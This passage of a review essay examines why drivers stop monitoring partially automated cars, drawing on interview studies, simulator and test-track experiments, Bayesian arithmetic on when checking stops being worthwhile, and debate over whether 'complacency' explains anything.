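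One driver said, "I trust technology, but didn't hear what the car said." This driver missed the false count through inattention. Andersen and colleagues write that such people chose not to take control anyway, but drivers can't choose to ignore an error they haven't heard.

Another driver said, "Earlier, it knew exactly what was where." The driver expected the car to be right again because it had been right at the first junction and about the pedestrian. Andersen and colleagues treat this as a reason for no longer listening closely. But the same expectation could lead a driver who heard the wrong number to assume they had miscounted. The quotation is too short to show which happened.

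The other two answers came from drivers who had noticed the mistake but did not act. One said, "I trust the programming more than the voice." This driver thought the speech could be wrong while the driving was fine, which was correct in this simulator. The other said, "It's a machine, it must know best," and trusted the car over their own eyes. If the car had swerved, the first driver would have had a reason to brake, but the second might have explained the swerve away too.

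Only one of the four answers mentions anything the car had done earlier. Two are about technology or machines in general, and people can hold such opinions before they get into the car. The paper doesn't report how many people gave each answer.

### Expecting the car to act

The error on Volvo's test track was more dangerous, because the car drove straight at a garbage bag or a dummy car. Gustavsson and others analysed the drivers' explanations in *What were they thinking?* (2018), and Pipkorn and colleagues summarise the results. About 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. And 77 per cent said they had seen no need to act themselves, or had seen the need too late.

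This explanation is incomplete, because many drivers who avoided the obstacle gave similar answers. Of these drivers, 74 per cent had also expected the car to act or had been unsure whether it would, but 85 per cent had seen that they needed to act, some of them late. Most of them had therefore thought the car might act, but stopped waiting for it to do so.

The two percentages are hard to compare because the 74 per cent includes people who were unsure, while the 95 per cent apparently does not. The summary therefore doesn't show how many of the successful drivers firmly expected the car to brake. The difference between "late" and "too late" may also reflect little more than whether the driver hit the bag. If two drivers both understood the danger a second and a half before the bag, and one steered around it while the other clipped it, only the second would have understood too late.

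Oddly, about 15 per cent of the drivers who steered around the obstacle apparently did not report seeing a need to act. Perhaps they steered before thinking, or gave answers that were hard to classify.

The test-track cameras recorded the drivers' eyes, faces and hands, but evidence of what the drivers understood had to come largely from their own accounts. Conclusions about their understanding therefore depend heavily on whether those accounts are accurate.

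### What Tesla drivers say

The Danish and Swedish drivers had used their automated cars for half an hour at most. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 people who had used Tesla's Autopilot for more than two years on average, mostly on motorways. Most also had Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of a Level 2 system that works on city streets. In 46 of the interviews, drivers described complacency with Autopilot, such as reading or working instead of watching the road. The researchers link this to the system's consistently good performance.

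Some of these people had missed real errors. One was talking to a companion on a familiar road, looked up, and saw a large block of Styrofoam ahead. The car did not react and ran it over. Another got out a laptop on an empty country road and didn't notice when the car entered a small town where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour lower. A police officer noticed that the car was speeding. Both drivers had been looking away, whereas many of the Volvo drivers said they saw the problem and trusted the car to solve it.

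A third driver described replying to emails on familiar roads, looking away from the windscreen for 15 to 20 seconds at a time. Autopilot's record may have made this habit easier to keep up, but it can't have started it, because the driver said they had always done this sort of thing and used to read an entire *Wall Street Journal* on a phone in a Honda Civic.

The interviews are more informative where people compare Autopilot with Full Self-Driving Beta. Thirty-one said they were more ready to take over with the Beta. One put their attention at 80 per cent of its normal level with Autopilot and 200 per cent with the Beta. Another felt less prepared with Autopilot because it had never done as much wrong. Autopilot had made almost no errors for these people, while the Beta had made many. A careless or cautious personality can't explain the difference in readiness, because each person had driven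 with both systems.

The two systems differed in other ways, though. City streets demand more attention than motorways, whatever the car does. Tesla had also emailed Beta users to tell them not to become complacent and to warn that the car might do the wrong thing "at the worst time", according to *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the same interviews. A driver who had read that email might have gripped the wheel from the first mile, before the system had made any mistakes.

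*I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), another analysis of these 103 interviews, found that 79 per cent of the drivers correctly said that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90 per cent called it a hands-on feature. It concludes that a correct understanding of the system did not prevent complacency. However, 75 per cent also agreed that there were no safety issues with Autopilot. Many drivers therefore knew they had to supervise the car but apparently didn't believe there were many errors to catch. One driver said that Autopilot had, "rightly or wrongly", created this trust "by its consistency".

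The participants came mainly from Tesla forums and were overwhelmingly men, and only one researcher sorted their answers into themes for the 2023 paper. The 46 complacent drivers are therefore good evidence that some experienced users behave this way, but they don't show how common the behaviour is among Tesla owners.

### Drivers who say they got better at it

Some drivers don't feel less watchful as they gain experience. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. Some did describe lapses in attention. One had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another said it was possible to zone out and not remember driving.

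Several drivers said they had learned the system's habits and could anticipate what it would do. Some had become better at recognising early signs of trouble, such as particular lane markings or junction layouts. One said taking over was less scary after the first few times. Another never fully trusted the car, which had handled certain junctions the same way on 98 of about a hundred drives before doing something different "out of the blue".

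These accounts are consistent with the idea that a clean record makes drivers less careful, because these drivers learned mostly from the car's mistakes. A driver who has seen the car hesitate at a certain kind of junction knows to watch it there, but someone whose car has never hesitated has no such clue. The skill may also be narrow, since knowing which lane markings the car misreads is little help with a fault it has never shown. It can also go out of date. One driver described having to rebuild trust after each software update by relearning what the car could and couldn't do.

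Nobody tested whether these drivers really catch errors sooner. People who spot most of a car's errors early will naturally remember the ones they spotted.

### Beliefs that drivers bring with them

In *Mind Over Matter* (2025), Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson had 16 people think aloud as they drove on a public highway near Gothenburg, to examine mistakes closer to when they happened. The car had a Level 2 system and an apparent Level 3 system, which was actually a driver hidden in the back seat. Each person used two displays in random order, an older design and one meant to clarify what each system could do and what the driver was responsible for.

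| Driver's error | Older display | Clearer display | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to do something the car had asked for | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Did something wrong or unnecessary | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Confused the driving modes | 10 | 15 | 8 |

The clearer display brought no overall improvement, with 33 errors against 31. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that preconceptions were a major cause. Some drivers had picked up ideas from the media, and others assumed the car would work like the cruise control in their own. One driver wanted to use the Level 3 system in the city because they had read that it worked well there, although the instructions had limited it to certain larger roads. Both failures to respond occurred when the Level 3 system was handing back control. The drivers moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons to take over, apparently thinking they had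 only been holding it wrongly.

These were errors in using the systems, so they don't directly explain why people miss a car's own errors. Some of the misunderstandings made drivers more careful, as when they kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road at Level 3. The study shows that people can misjudge a car before it has any track record. But five people made all 37 of the wrong or unnecessary actions, so this could be a serious problem for a few drivers and hardly matter for the rest.

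The method has an advantage over an ordinary interview because the researchers found each error on video, compared what the driver was saying at that moment with the later interview, and named a cause only when the evidence agreed. But they assigned each error to one of four sources: the driver's idea of what the system was for, expectations from elsewhere, experience with other systems, or trust in the car in a given situation. None of these covers a driver who was distracted or whose finger slipped, so the choice of categories partly determined the conclusion that beliefs caused the errors.

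A week of good driving may encourage mistaken beliefs too. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (2025), Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues interviewed nine people who had commuted in a Tesla for five days, with instructions to use Autopilot only on a divided highway. Four thought it could also get around roundabouts, stop at red lights and react at junctions. Only two correctly said the version they had driven could do none of these things. The researchers didn't ask about these beliefs before the week began, so the four may have generalised from the highway or believed it all along. Salehi and colleagues also warn that such answers do not translate directly into behaviour.

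### How far to believe them

A driver who says "I stopped listening because the car had done so well" is claiming to know the cause of their inattention. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to such causes and offer a plausible one instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

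Anyone asked to guess why a person had stopped listening to a reliable car would probably blame its reliability. The Danish drivers may have been guessing too. An experimenter could check this by describing the drive to people who hadn't taken part and asking them to explain the missed error. If they gave the same explanations as the drivers, the drivers' explanations would be weak evidence about the cause.

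This objection is weaker against other things that drivers say. The person who said they hadn't heard the car was reporting an experience, which nobody else is better placed to report, although someone who had heard the number and forgotten it might say the same. The Volvo drivers who said they had expected the car to act were reporting a belief, and hindsight could more easily distort that report, as it could their trust ratings.

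Blaming the car's record is also more comfortable than admitting to a daydream, because it makes inattention look reasonable and shifts some of the responsibility to the car. But comfort doesn't explain everything drivers said. The trained Volvo drivers told researchers from their own company that they had expected the car to do something their training had said it could not do, and some Tesla drivers described falling asleep or working on a laptop. These admissions don't make the drivers look good, so they are more believable than claims to be unusually alert.

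There is some direct evidence against such claims. In a simulator study at Macquarie University, which Downes (2025) describes in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, drivers using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than those driving by hand, but travelled farther before reacting to hazards. This happened both with hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and with surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference. Some of the delay could also have come from moving hands and feet back to the controls, which would slow drivers down without making them less aware.

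This makes it harder to accept the claim of 47 Tesla drivers that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings. Nordhoff and colleagues suspect that overreliance and fatigue may reduce drivers' real awareness even when they report an increase. Drivers could still be noticing more about the neighbouring lanes while noticing less about their own. One spent a lot of time looking into other cars and estimated that about one driver in ten was on the phone. The same person admitted to hitting road debris early on, after trusting Autopilot too much.

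Drivers' explanations are most convincing when other evidence supports them. The Volvo drivers' claim that they were waiting for the car to act fits the videos, in which drivers who reported high trust looked surprised about as early as the others but steered later. The Danish experiment had no such check. If the experimenters had stopped some drives just after the false announcement and asked how many cars the voice had reported, they could have distinguished people who never took in the number from people who heard it and deferred to the car.

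Without a check like that, the comments can show that different failures occur, but not how often each one happens or whether a driver with a less reliable car would have caught the same error.

Interviews with Tesla owners also cover only the errors that the drivers eventually discovered, whether through a bump, a fright or a police stop. The Danish experimenters, by contrast, knew that the count was false and could ask about it.

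## Is it unreasonable to stop checking a car that has never failed?

"Earlier, it knew exactly what was where," one of the Danish drivers said. That is a reasonable argument for paying less attention. Most people stopped checking their calculators long ago, and they were right to. A few hundred faultless trips are also a good enough reason to stop checking a car if a missed error would do little harm. But hardly any driver will ever make enough faultless trips to justify stopping when a missed error could kill someone.

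### What would an ideal observer do?

The best-known defence of people who check less is *Attention and complacency* (2000), in which the psychologist Neville Moray and Inagaki argue that a person is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. The ideal observer divides their looks among several things to keep the total expected loss as low as possible. Moray made the same case in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), where he calls people who check too much "sceptical" and people who check about the right amount "eutactic".

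Even an ideal observer misses some failures. Suppose a fault on a gauge stays visible for ten seconds, and the observer's other work is important enough that the best schedule allows one look at the gauge every 20 seconds. The observer will catch only half of the faults, and catching more would mean neglecting more important work. An experimenter who counted only missed faults would call this observer complacent.

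Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Merritt and colleagues accept part of the argument. They note that shifting attention from a reliable machine to one's own tasks may be rational, and that inferring complacency from a missed error is somewhat circular when missed errors are part of its definition.

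For a proper test, the experimenter would therefore have to measure when and how often people look, and separately calculate how often they should look. That calculation would depend on how frequent failures are, how long each one stays visible, how serious a miss is and how much each look detracts from the other tasks. The experimenter would also have to tell people how much weight to give misses and the other tasks, or pay them accordingly, because someone who thinks the fuel tanks matter most will have a different ideal schedule from someone who thinks the gauges do. In the flight simulation of the early 1990s, the instructions gave priority to the other tasks, so a low detection rate there doesn't establish complacency in Moray's sense. The gap between the constant and alternating groups is harder to excuse, because both had the same instructions.

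Bagheri and Jamieson attempted the missing calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, found the way with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. When the automation's reliability was constant and high, people's monitoring carried a higher penalty than the model's recommended strategy, but it became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because people made complacent by a good record should get worse at monitoring as the record grows.

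In their model, however, the best checking schedule was the same no matter how reliable the automation was, so people with the more reliable machine had no reason to check it less. With different costs built into the model, the best schedule could depend on reliability. People can also become more efficient while still checking too little.

The ideal checking schedule is stricter for a driver than for someone watching gauges, because the driver has less time to respond. On Volvo's test track, drivers had about three seconds after the car in front swerved. A driver who needs half of that time to steer clear would have to look at the road at least every second and a half to be sure of avoiding the obstacle. That is close to the constant supervision required at Level 2. Inagaki and Itoh's (2013) framework for describing overreliance includes both the time available for a human to intervene and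 the benefits the driver expects from relying on the car. Looking away for five seconds could be reckless in a car that can hit a barrier in three, even if it would be sensible with a system whose errors take a minute to matter.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary by Sharpe and Tyndall, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible. If so, a driver whose mind wanders for a few seconds has not necessarily made a decision, good or bad. But this does not excuse a driver who decides to answer emails, because that is a choice about how much to check.

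### When does a check stop paying?

Simple arithmetic can show whether it is reasonable for a driver to stop checking. The figures here are only illustrative, and they are based on a simplified case in which the driver either checks or doesn't check on each trip.

Suppose the driver starts with no idea how often the car fails, and considers every failure chance *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A car with failure chance *p* gets through *n* trips without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each faultless trip makes high values of *p* less believable. Averaging *p* over what remains believable gives

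expected failure chance on the next trip = ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before the first trip the expected chance is a half, and after eight faultless trips it is a tenth.

Let *c* be the effort of checking throughout one trip plus the value of whatever else the driver could have been doing, and let *L* be the loss from a missed failure. If checking always catches the failure and prevents the loss, it is worthwhile after *n* faultless trips as long as the expected loss without checking, *L*/(*n* + 2), is greater than *c*. With *L* = 500 and *c* = 1, checking is worthwhile for a driver who has had up to 497 faultless trips. At 498 the two sides are equal, and beyond that *c* is greater. Someone who makes two trips a day would reach that point in about eight months.

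Under these assumptions, it is sensible to stop checking eventually, and a driver who never stopped would be what Moray called sceptical. A driver who is bad at checking should stop sooner. If checking catches only 60 per cent of failures, the break-even point falls to 298 trips.

The uniform prior is also too pessimistic for a car on sale, because it treats a car that fails on nine trips out of ten as being as likely as one that fails on one in a hundred. Someone with good reason to expect one failure in a thousand trips would put the expected loss from skipping a check at half the burden of making one, and would never need to start checking. Other people's trips can provide such a reason, but a Level 2 car's low crash rate wouldn't be enough, because its drivers may have prevented many crashes by checking. A driver deciding whether to stop would need to know how often the car fails, including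 the failures that drivers caught.

The driver has reason to keep checking a little longer than the formula suggests, because the formula counts only the benefit on the next trip, and a check can also reveal that the car is more likely to fail than it seemed. If the driver in the example caught a failure on the 499th trip, the expected failure chance would double to about 1 in 250, and checking would be worthwhile again for roughly another 500 trips.

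### What a clean record cannot prove

The car could also be worse than an average suggests. Statisticians often use a record to rule out high failure rates. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a car would have only a 5 per cent chance of a record this clean. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

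| Faultless trips | Expected failure chance | 95% upper bound | Expected loss from not checking (*L* = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 45.1% | 71.4 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 9.6 |
| 498 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 1.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.3 |

After five faultless trips, the driver can't rule out that the car fails on 45 per cent of trips. Drivers who wanted to be safe even if the true failure rate was at the upper bound would keep checking for about 1,500 trips, three times as long as those who went by the average. The Munich drivers had completed only four faultless commutes when they set out on the fifth, which gives an upper bound of 53 per cent. They presumably had other reasons to think the car was better than that, but its record alone was very weak evidence.

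The loss of 500 in the example is also far too small if a failure can kill. If a driver would pay ten pence to avoid checking on one trip, a missed failure costs £50, about the price of touching up a scratch. Suppose a death counts as a loss of £2 million and one missed failure in a thousand is fatal. Even ignoring injuries and damage, the average loss is then £2,000, or 20,000 times the cost of checking, and the break-even point rises to about 20,000 trips. At two trips a day that takes 27 years, and the driver will have changed the car and its software several times by then. If every missed failure were fatal, it would take about 27,000 years.

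Drivers who consider only their own safety will stop checking too early, because a missed error can also hurt pedestrians and people in other cars. Those people gain nothing from the driver's freedom to read a message.

All of this assumes that the next trip is like the previous ones, but a software update can change how the car handles even the same commute. The Munich drivers had never seen their car meet a construction barrier, so for barriers their *n* was zero. The formula then gives a failure chance of a half, which only means that they had no evidence. Inagaki and Itoh include the driver's "chances of observation" in their description of overtrust. A driver can observe lane keeping every minute but may go years without seeing how the car responds to an overturned lorry.

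Aerossurance describes a railway case in which relying on such a record nearly proved fatal. In May 2015, a team working on the track near Doncaster walked back from the site while trains were still running, and nothing happened. They assumed they could safely do the same after lunch, and had a near miss with a train. By the formula, one uneventful walk gives an upper bound of 95 per cent. The team later agreed that complacency had been a factor. The word seems fair here, because one safe walk gives hardly any evidence about when the next train will come.

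### Is a more reliable car still safer?

If drivers check a reliable car less, they will miss a larger share of its failures. But there are also fewer failures to miss, and the harm depends on both:

harm = failure rate × chance of missing a failure × average harm from a missed failure.

Suppose one car fails 100 times in 10,000 trips and its drivers miss a fifth of the failures. A second car fails 10 times in 10,000 trips, but its drivers have grown used to it and miss three fifths of the failures. The third row of the table shows very attentive drivers in the first car. All the figures are invented.

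| | Failures per 10,000 trips | Share missed | Missed failures per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable car | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More reliable car | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Less reliable car, very attentive drivers | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The more reliable car has 70 per cent fewer missed failures than the first, although its drivers are much worse at catching them. The gain would disappear if the share of failures missed rose tenfold, matching the tenfold drop in failures. That can't happen to drivers who already missed a fifth of the failures, because missing all of them would be only a fivefold rise. It could happen to drivers who started out very attentive, as in the third row, where switching to the more reliable car raises missed failures from five to six.

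Small improvements in reliability are riskier. If failures halve while the share missed triples, missed failures rise by half. In the Munich experiment, close calls were about twice as common among drivers of the faultless car. If that gap were real and entirely due to the car's record, a car would have to fail less than half as often as a less reliable one to have fewer close calls. The experiment is too small for that figure to be reliable, but it suggests that a tenfold improvement would be more than enough.

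The failures that remain may also be worse. Common faults are the easiest for engineers to find and fix, so those left occur in rare and strange situations, which drivers are also less prepared for. In the example, the more reliable car would lose its advantage if each missed failure did 3.3 times as much harm.

A car can be safer than the one it replaced even if its drivers are wrong to check less. If they still missed only a fifth of the failures, they would miss two in 10,000 trips instead of six. If each missed failure caused a loss of 500, catching those four would be worth 0.2 per trip, which is less than the cost of checking. If each caused a loss of 20,000, catching them would be worth 8 per trip, and checking less would be a serious mistake.

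### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The arithmetic doesn't depend on the word complacency, and Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that researchers could do without it too. They call complacency a folk model, an everyday idea that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad notion into measurable parts, that no result could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

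The first charge is easiest to see in the definitions of complacency. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, lists several, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion. It points out that looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency, because nobody has said how self-satisfaction arises or how it makes a person less vigilant. An investigator who blames a driver's crash on complacency explains nothing if the crash is the only evidence of complacency.

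According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators who reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance wonders whether this was partly a convenient label. A category that fits three-quarters of the cases does little to distinguish between them. Knowing how often the same workers were equally "complacent" on days when nothing happened would be more informative.

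Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that many experiments support these three concepts. They argue that the concepts are distinct from how well a person performs, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires. They also reject the claim that the concepts can't be proved false.

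The reply is convincing about trust. Researchers can measure trust before anything goes wrong, and predictions based on it can fail. For example, people who scored high on Singh and colleagues' questionnaire were expected to catch fewer failures, but they caught more. That result would have been impossible if trust were just another name for poor performance. Still, researchers looked for an explanation of the finding and kept the idea of complacency. That may be good science, but it is also how a theory survives regardless of the data.

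The reply offers less support for the concept of complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example but is not one of the three concepts in the reply's title. Complacency could meet the same standard if researchers measured checking directly and compared it with a calculated ideal, as Moray wanted, but few have done so. Without that comparison, "complacent" often means only that a person missed something, and Dekker and Hollnagel's first criticism still applies.

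Their criticism does not undermine the experimental results, though. People caught fewer faults when the automation's reliability was constant, whatever the cause is called. The second charge is also too strong for the more specific versions of the idea. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* limits complacency to situations where a person's own tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The 1993 experiment in which people had only the gauges to watch could have contradicted that claim but did not.

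Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. Pipkorn and colleagues' timings of drivers' surprise, hand movements and steering are a good example of how useful this can be. But if researchers ignored states of mind altogether, they couldn't distinguish a driver who never saw the garbage bag from one who saw it and expected the car to brake.

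Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, objected more broadly to treating people as components of work systems, a habit they trace to Newton and to an eighteenth-century mechanical view of human beings. The calculation of missed failures does this by giving the driver a miss rate, as if the driver were a second sensor. It is still useful for comparing two cars, as long as nobody treats the rate as a fixed property of the driver, since the same person might miss 5 per cent of failures in one car and 60 per cent in another.

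Aerossurance describes a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. This distinction goes some way towards breaking complacency into parts. A driver who failed to perceive the risk misjudges the chance of failure, while one who accepted it may judge the chance correctly but think the loss is small or checking is too much trouble. An experimenter could tell them apart before any failure by asking how likely they think the car is to make a dangerous mistake on the next trip. Better information about the car might change the behaviour of a driver who misjudges the risk, but it would do little for one who already knows the odds.

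## Does one failure bring attention back?

A driver learns more about the odds of failure from watching the car fail than from any manual. In experiments, a failure brings attention back, but the effect can fade within minutes, and there is little sign that it helps drivers catch a different kind of error later. The evidence on trust is much better than the evidence on attention, because few researchers have tracked where drivers look after a failure, and even fewer have made the car fail again to see which drivers catch it.

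### After a swerve into the next lane

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving each make three 15-minute motorway drives in a Level 3 simulator. The participants could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The experimenters asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze between the video and the road.

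On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the car was highly reliable. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the experimenters said that half of the payment depended on driving performance, though everyone got the full amount. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations.

| | Low risk | High risk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
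| Trust (out of 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

So drivers watched the road more when they had reason to, even though nobody had told them about the system's limits. The high-risk drive always came second, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since people usually trust a system more as they get used to it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the swerves from that of the rain or the money.

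On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers this happened roughly two and four minutes into the drive, and for the others after about ten and twelve minutes. In the early group, trust fell after the first swerve. It was rising again ten seconds after the second one ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. Drivers also looked at the road more after the failure, then went back to the video. Their monitoring did not differ significantly between the start and end of the drive. The changes over the drive accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation in trust and 19 per cent of the variation in monitoring.

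These recovery results come from only 20 drivers (19 for monitoring), so a small lasting increase in attention could have gone undetected. The car's earlier record was also not completely clean, because all the drivers had seen the slight swerves on the previous drive. The experimenters tried to deal with this by telling them that each drive used a different version of the system.

Ebinger and colleagues regard the rapid adjustment as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and worry that drivers lose the benefits of automation while their trust is low. For catching errors, the more important worry seems to be that trust returns too soon. A car that has left its lane twice in five minutes may well do it again, and ten minutes without an error are not much evidence that it won't.

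The length of the record before the failure made no detectable difference to how far trust fell. Trust dropped by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one (p = 0.63). With 20 people in each group, the late failure could plausibly have reduced trust by up to 19 percentage points more than the early one, or up to 12 points less. Earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed about whether late failures do more damage. One found that they did, using a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. Another found the opposite by adding up changes in trust during the session, which left little time to record the recovery from late failures.

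### A drift, then a garbage bag

None of this shows whether drivers who have seen one failure are better at catching the next. Victor and colleagues included a small test of this in their second test-track experiment. About 15 minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the lane to its left without warning. If the driver did nothing, it steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, the same 16 drivers came to the garbage bag.

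Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 hit the bag. Of the 60 drivers in the third experiment, who had seen no drift, 16 crashed. The crash rates were therefore 31 per cent for drivers with a previous failure and 27 per cent for those without one, a difference that chance could easily produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.76). Experiencing the drift gave no visible protection, though a group of 16 is too small to rule out a fairly large benefit. The comparison is also slightly biased against finding a benefit, because the 60 drivers had classroom training while the 16 had only read a manual.

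None of the five drivers who hit the bag had a hand on the wheel in the 15 seconds before impact. One of them, who had been about to steer but held back, explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." This driver's car had left its lane 15 minutes earlier.

Victor and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, which would fit the quick recovery in the simulator. Or they may have learned little from a failure to stay in lane about how the car would deal with an obstacle. A third possibility is that some drivers wrongly learned from the drift to wait for the car to act, since the six who did nothing saw it correct its own mistake. The published results don't show whether these six were the same people who hit the bag.

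Drivers who met the bag twice would provide a better test. If they steered around the second bag but still ignored a drift, that would suggest they had learned about bags without becoming more watchful in general.

### Three clean drives after a crash

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, followed trust over a longer series of drives. In a desktop simulator, 122 students each made seven drives, most lasting five or six minutes. At the end of the fourth, roadworks blocked the lane. For 38 students, the car steered around the roadworks. For 42, it beeped about six seconds ahead to ask the driver to take over. For the other 42, it drove on towards the roadworks without warning.

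Of the students who heard the beep, 41 avoided a crash, compared with 16 of those who got no warning. So six seconds was enough for nearly everyone who knew they had to act. Both groups had just watched the car complete three drives without an error, but no group encountered the roadworks on the first drive for comparison, so the crashes can't be attributed to that record.

Trust rose over the first three drives and fell after the fourth in both groups. The drop was slightly larger after the silent failure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Mishler suggests that students may have taken the unexplained beep for a failure. If one beep can reduce trust nearly as much as a crash, the repeated announced limits in the Munich experiment could have kept trust down in a similar way, although the groups there had differed from the start.

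Trust recovered only partly over the next three drives, which were faultless. It rose at first, then levelled off below its peak before the failure, at about the same level as before the first drive. Students who had experienced the silent failure also rated the remaining drives as more difficult than did students whose car had never failed, although the drives were identical. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, point out that the usual ratings before and after an experiment would not show these changes in trust.

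The students had about 15 minutes or more of good driving after the failure, longer than the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, yet their trust recovered less. Their failure was worse, since most of the students without a warning crashed. Mishler also told students to rate the system across all the drives, whereas Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust at that moment. A driver could reasonably give a low rating on the first question and a high one on the second. The second is probably more useful for predicting whether someone will look up from a video.

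Drivers who regain their trust after a failure may respond more slowly to the next one. Kamaraj et al. cite an experiment in which researchers led some people to trust an automated car and others to distrust it. The people led to trust it took longer to respond to a safety-critical situation. But Mishler did not record where students looked, and the car never failed again. The students who still had doubts on the seventh drive may have been watching the road closely, or they may simply have disliked the car.

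### What makes the effect last

The severity of the failure probably matters. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* was on an interstate highway in perfect weather when the car braked for nothing, dropping from 80 to about 40 miph almost instantly. The driver didn't use the system for about a month. That is much longer than any effect lasted in the simulators, where nobody could get hurt. But this is only one person's account, and switching a system off is different from watching it more closely. The account doesn't show how carefully the driver supervised the car after that month.

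The kind of error also affects how much drivers trust the car. In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans’ Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020), 80 people did a visual search task while a simulated car drove them along a straight road and a curvy one. Each drive had 12 events. Depending on the group, the car made no errors, missed four obstacles, gave four false alarms, or made two errors of each kind. At the end, drivers trusted the car less after misses than after false alarms. They also trusted it less when they thought the situation was riskier, as they did on the curvy road.

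That fits the 2019 braking experiment, in which earlier misses prepared drivers for a missed pedestrian but false alarms did not. But Azevedo-Sa and colleagues report trust ratings, not monitoring, and their main analysis appears to count each person's two drives as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The Tesla driver's experience shows that a false alarm can have a lasting effect if it is violent enough. Misses may lower trust more than false alarms do simply because they are usually more dangerous.

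A failure can't bring attention back if the driver doesn't notice it. A swerve lasting 20 seconds is hard to overlook, even for somebody watching a video. In the flight simulation of the early 1990s, by contrast, repeated failures did little to help people whose automation had constant reliability, perhaps because they overlooked so many of them. Most of the drivers whose turn signals vanished from the screen also missed the change. A wrong count of the cars at a junction would probably do less than a swerve to bring back a driver's attention, because the driver would first have to notice that the count was wrong.

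Drivers may also decide that a failure is specific to one kind of situation. This can be sensible, since a car that misreads faded lane markings may still be good at seeing lorries. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on people working with robots, cites earlier research which found that trust falls most after the first failure and less after later ones. It also suggests that people may adapt more easily to repeated failures of the same kind than to varied ones. For a driver, adapting could mean watching closely at one junction and relaxing everywhere else. Some of the Tesla users who felt they had become better at anticipating trouble described something like this.

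Information errors make the problem harder, because a car can talk well and drive badly, or the reverse. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) leaves open whether experience with one of a car's abilities gives people accurate expectations of another. It warns that a good conversation after a driving failure could make the driver accept the car again before its driving has improved. It proposes varying the quality of the car's advice and driving separately, then observing what people later delegate and monitor. In the Danish simulator, such a test could show whether a driver who had caught the false count would watch the steering more closely or only listen more carefully to the voice.

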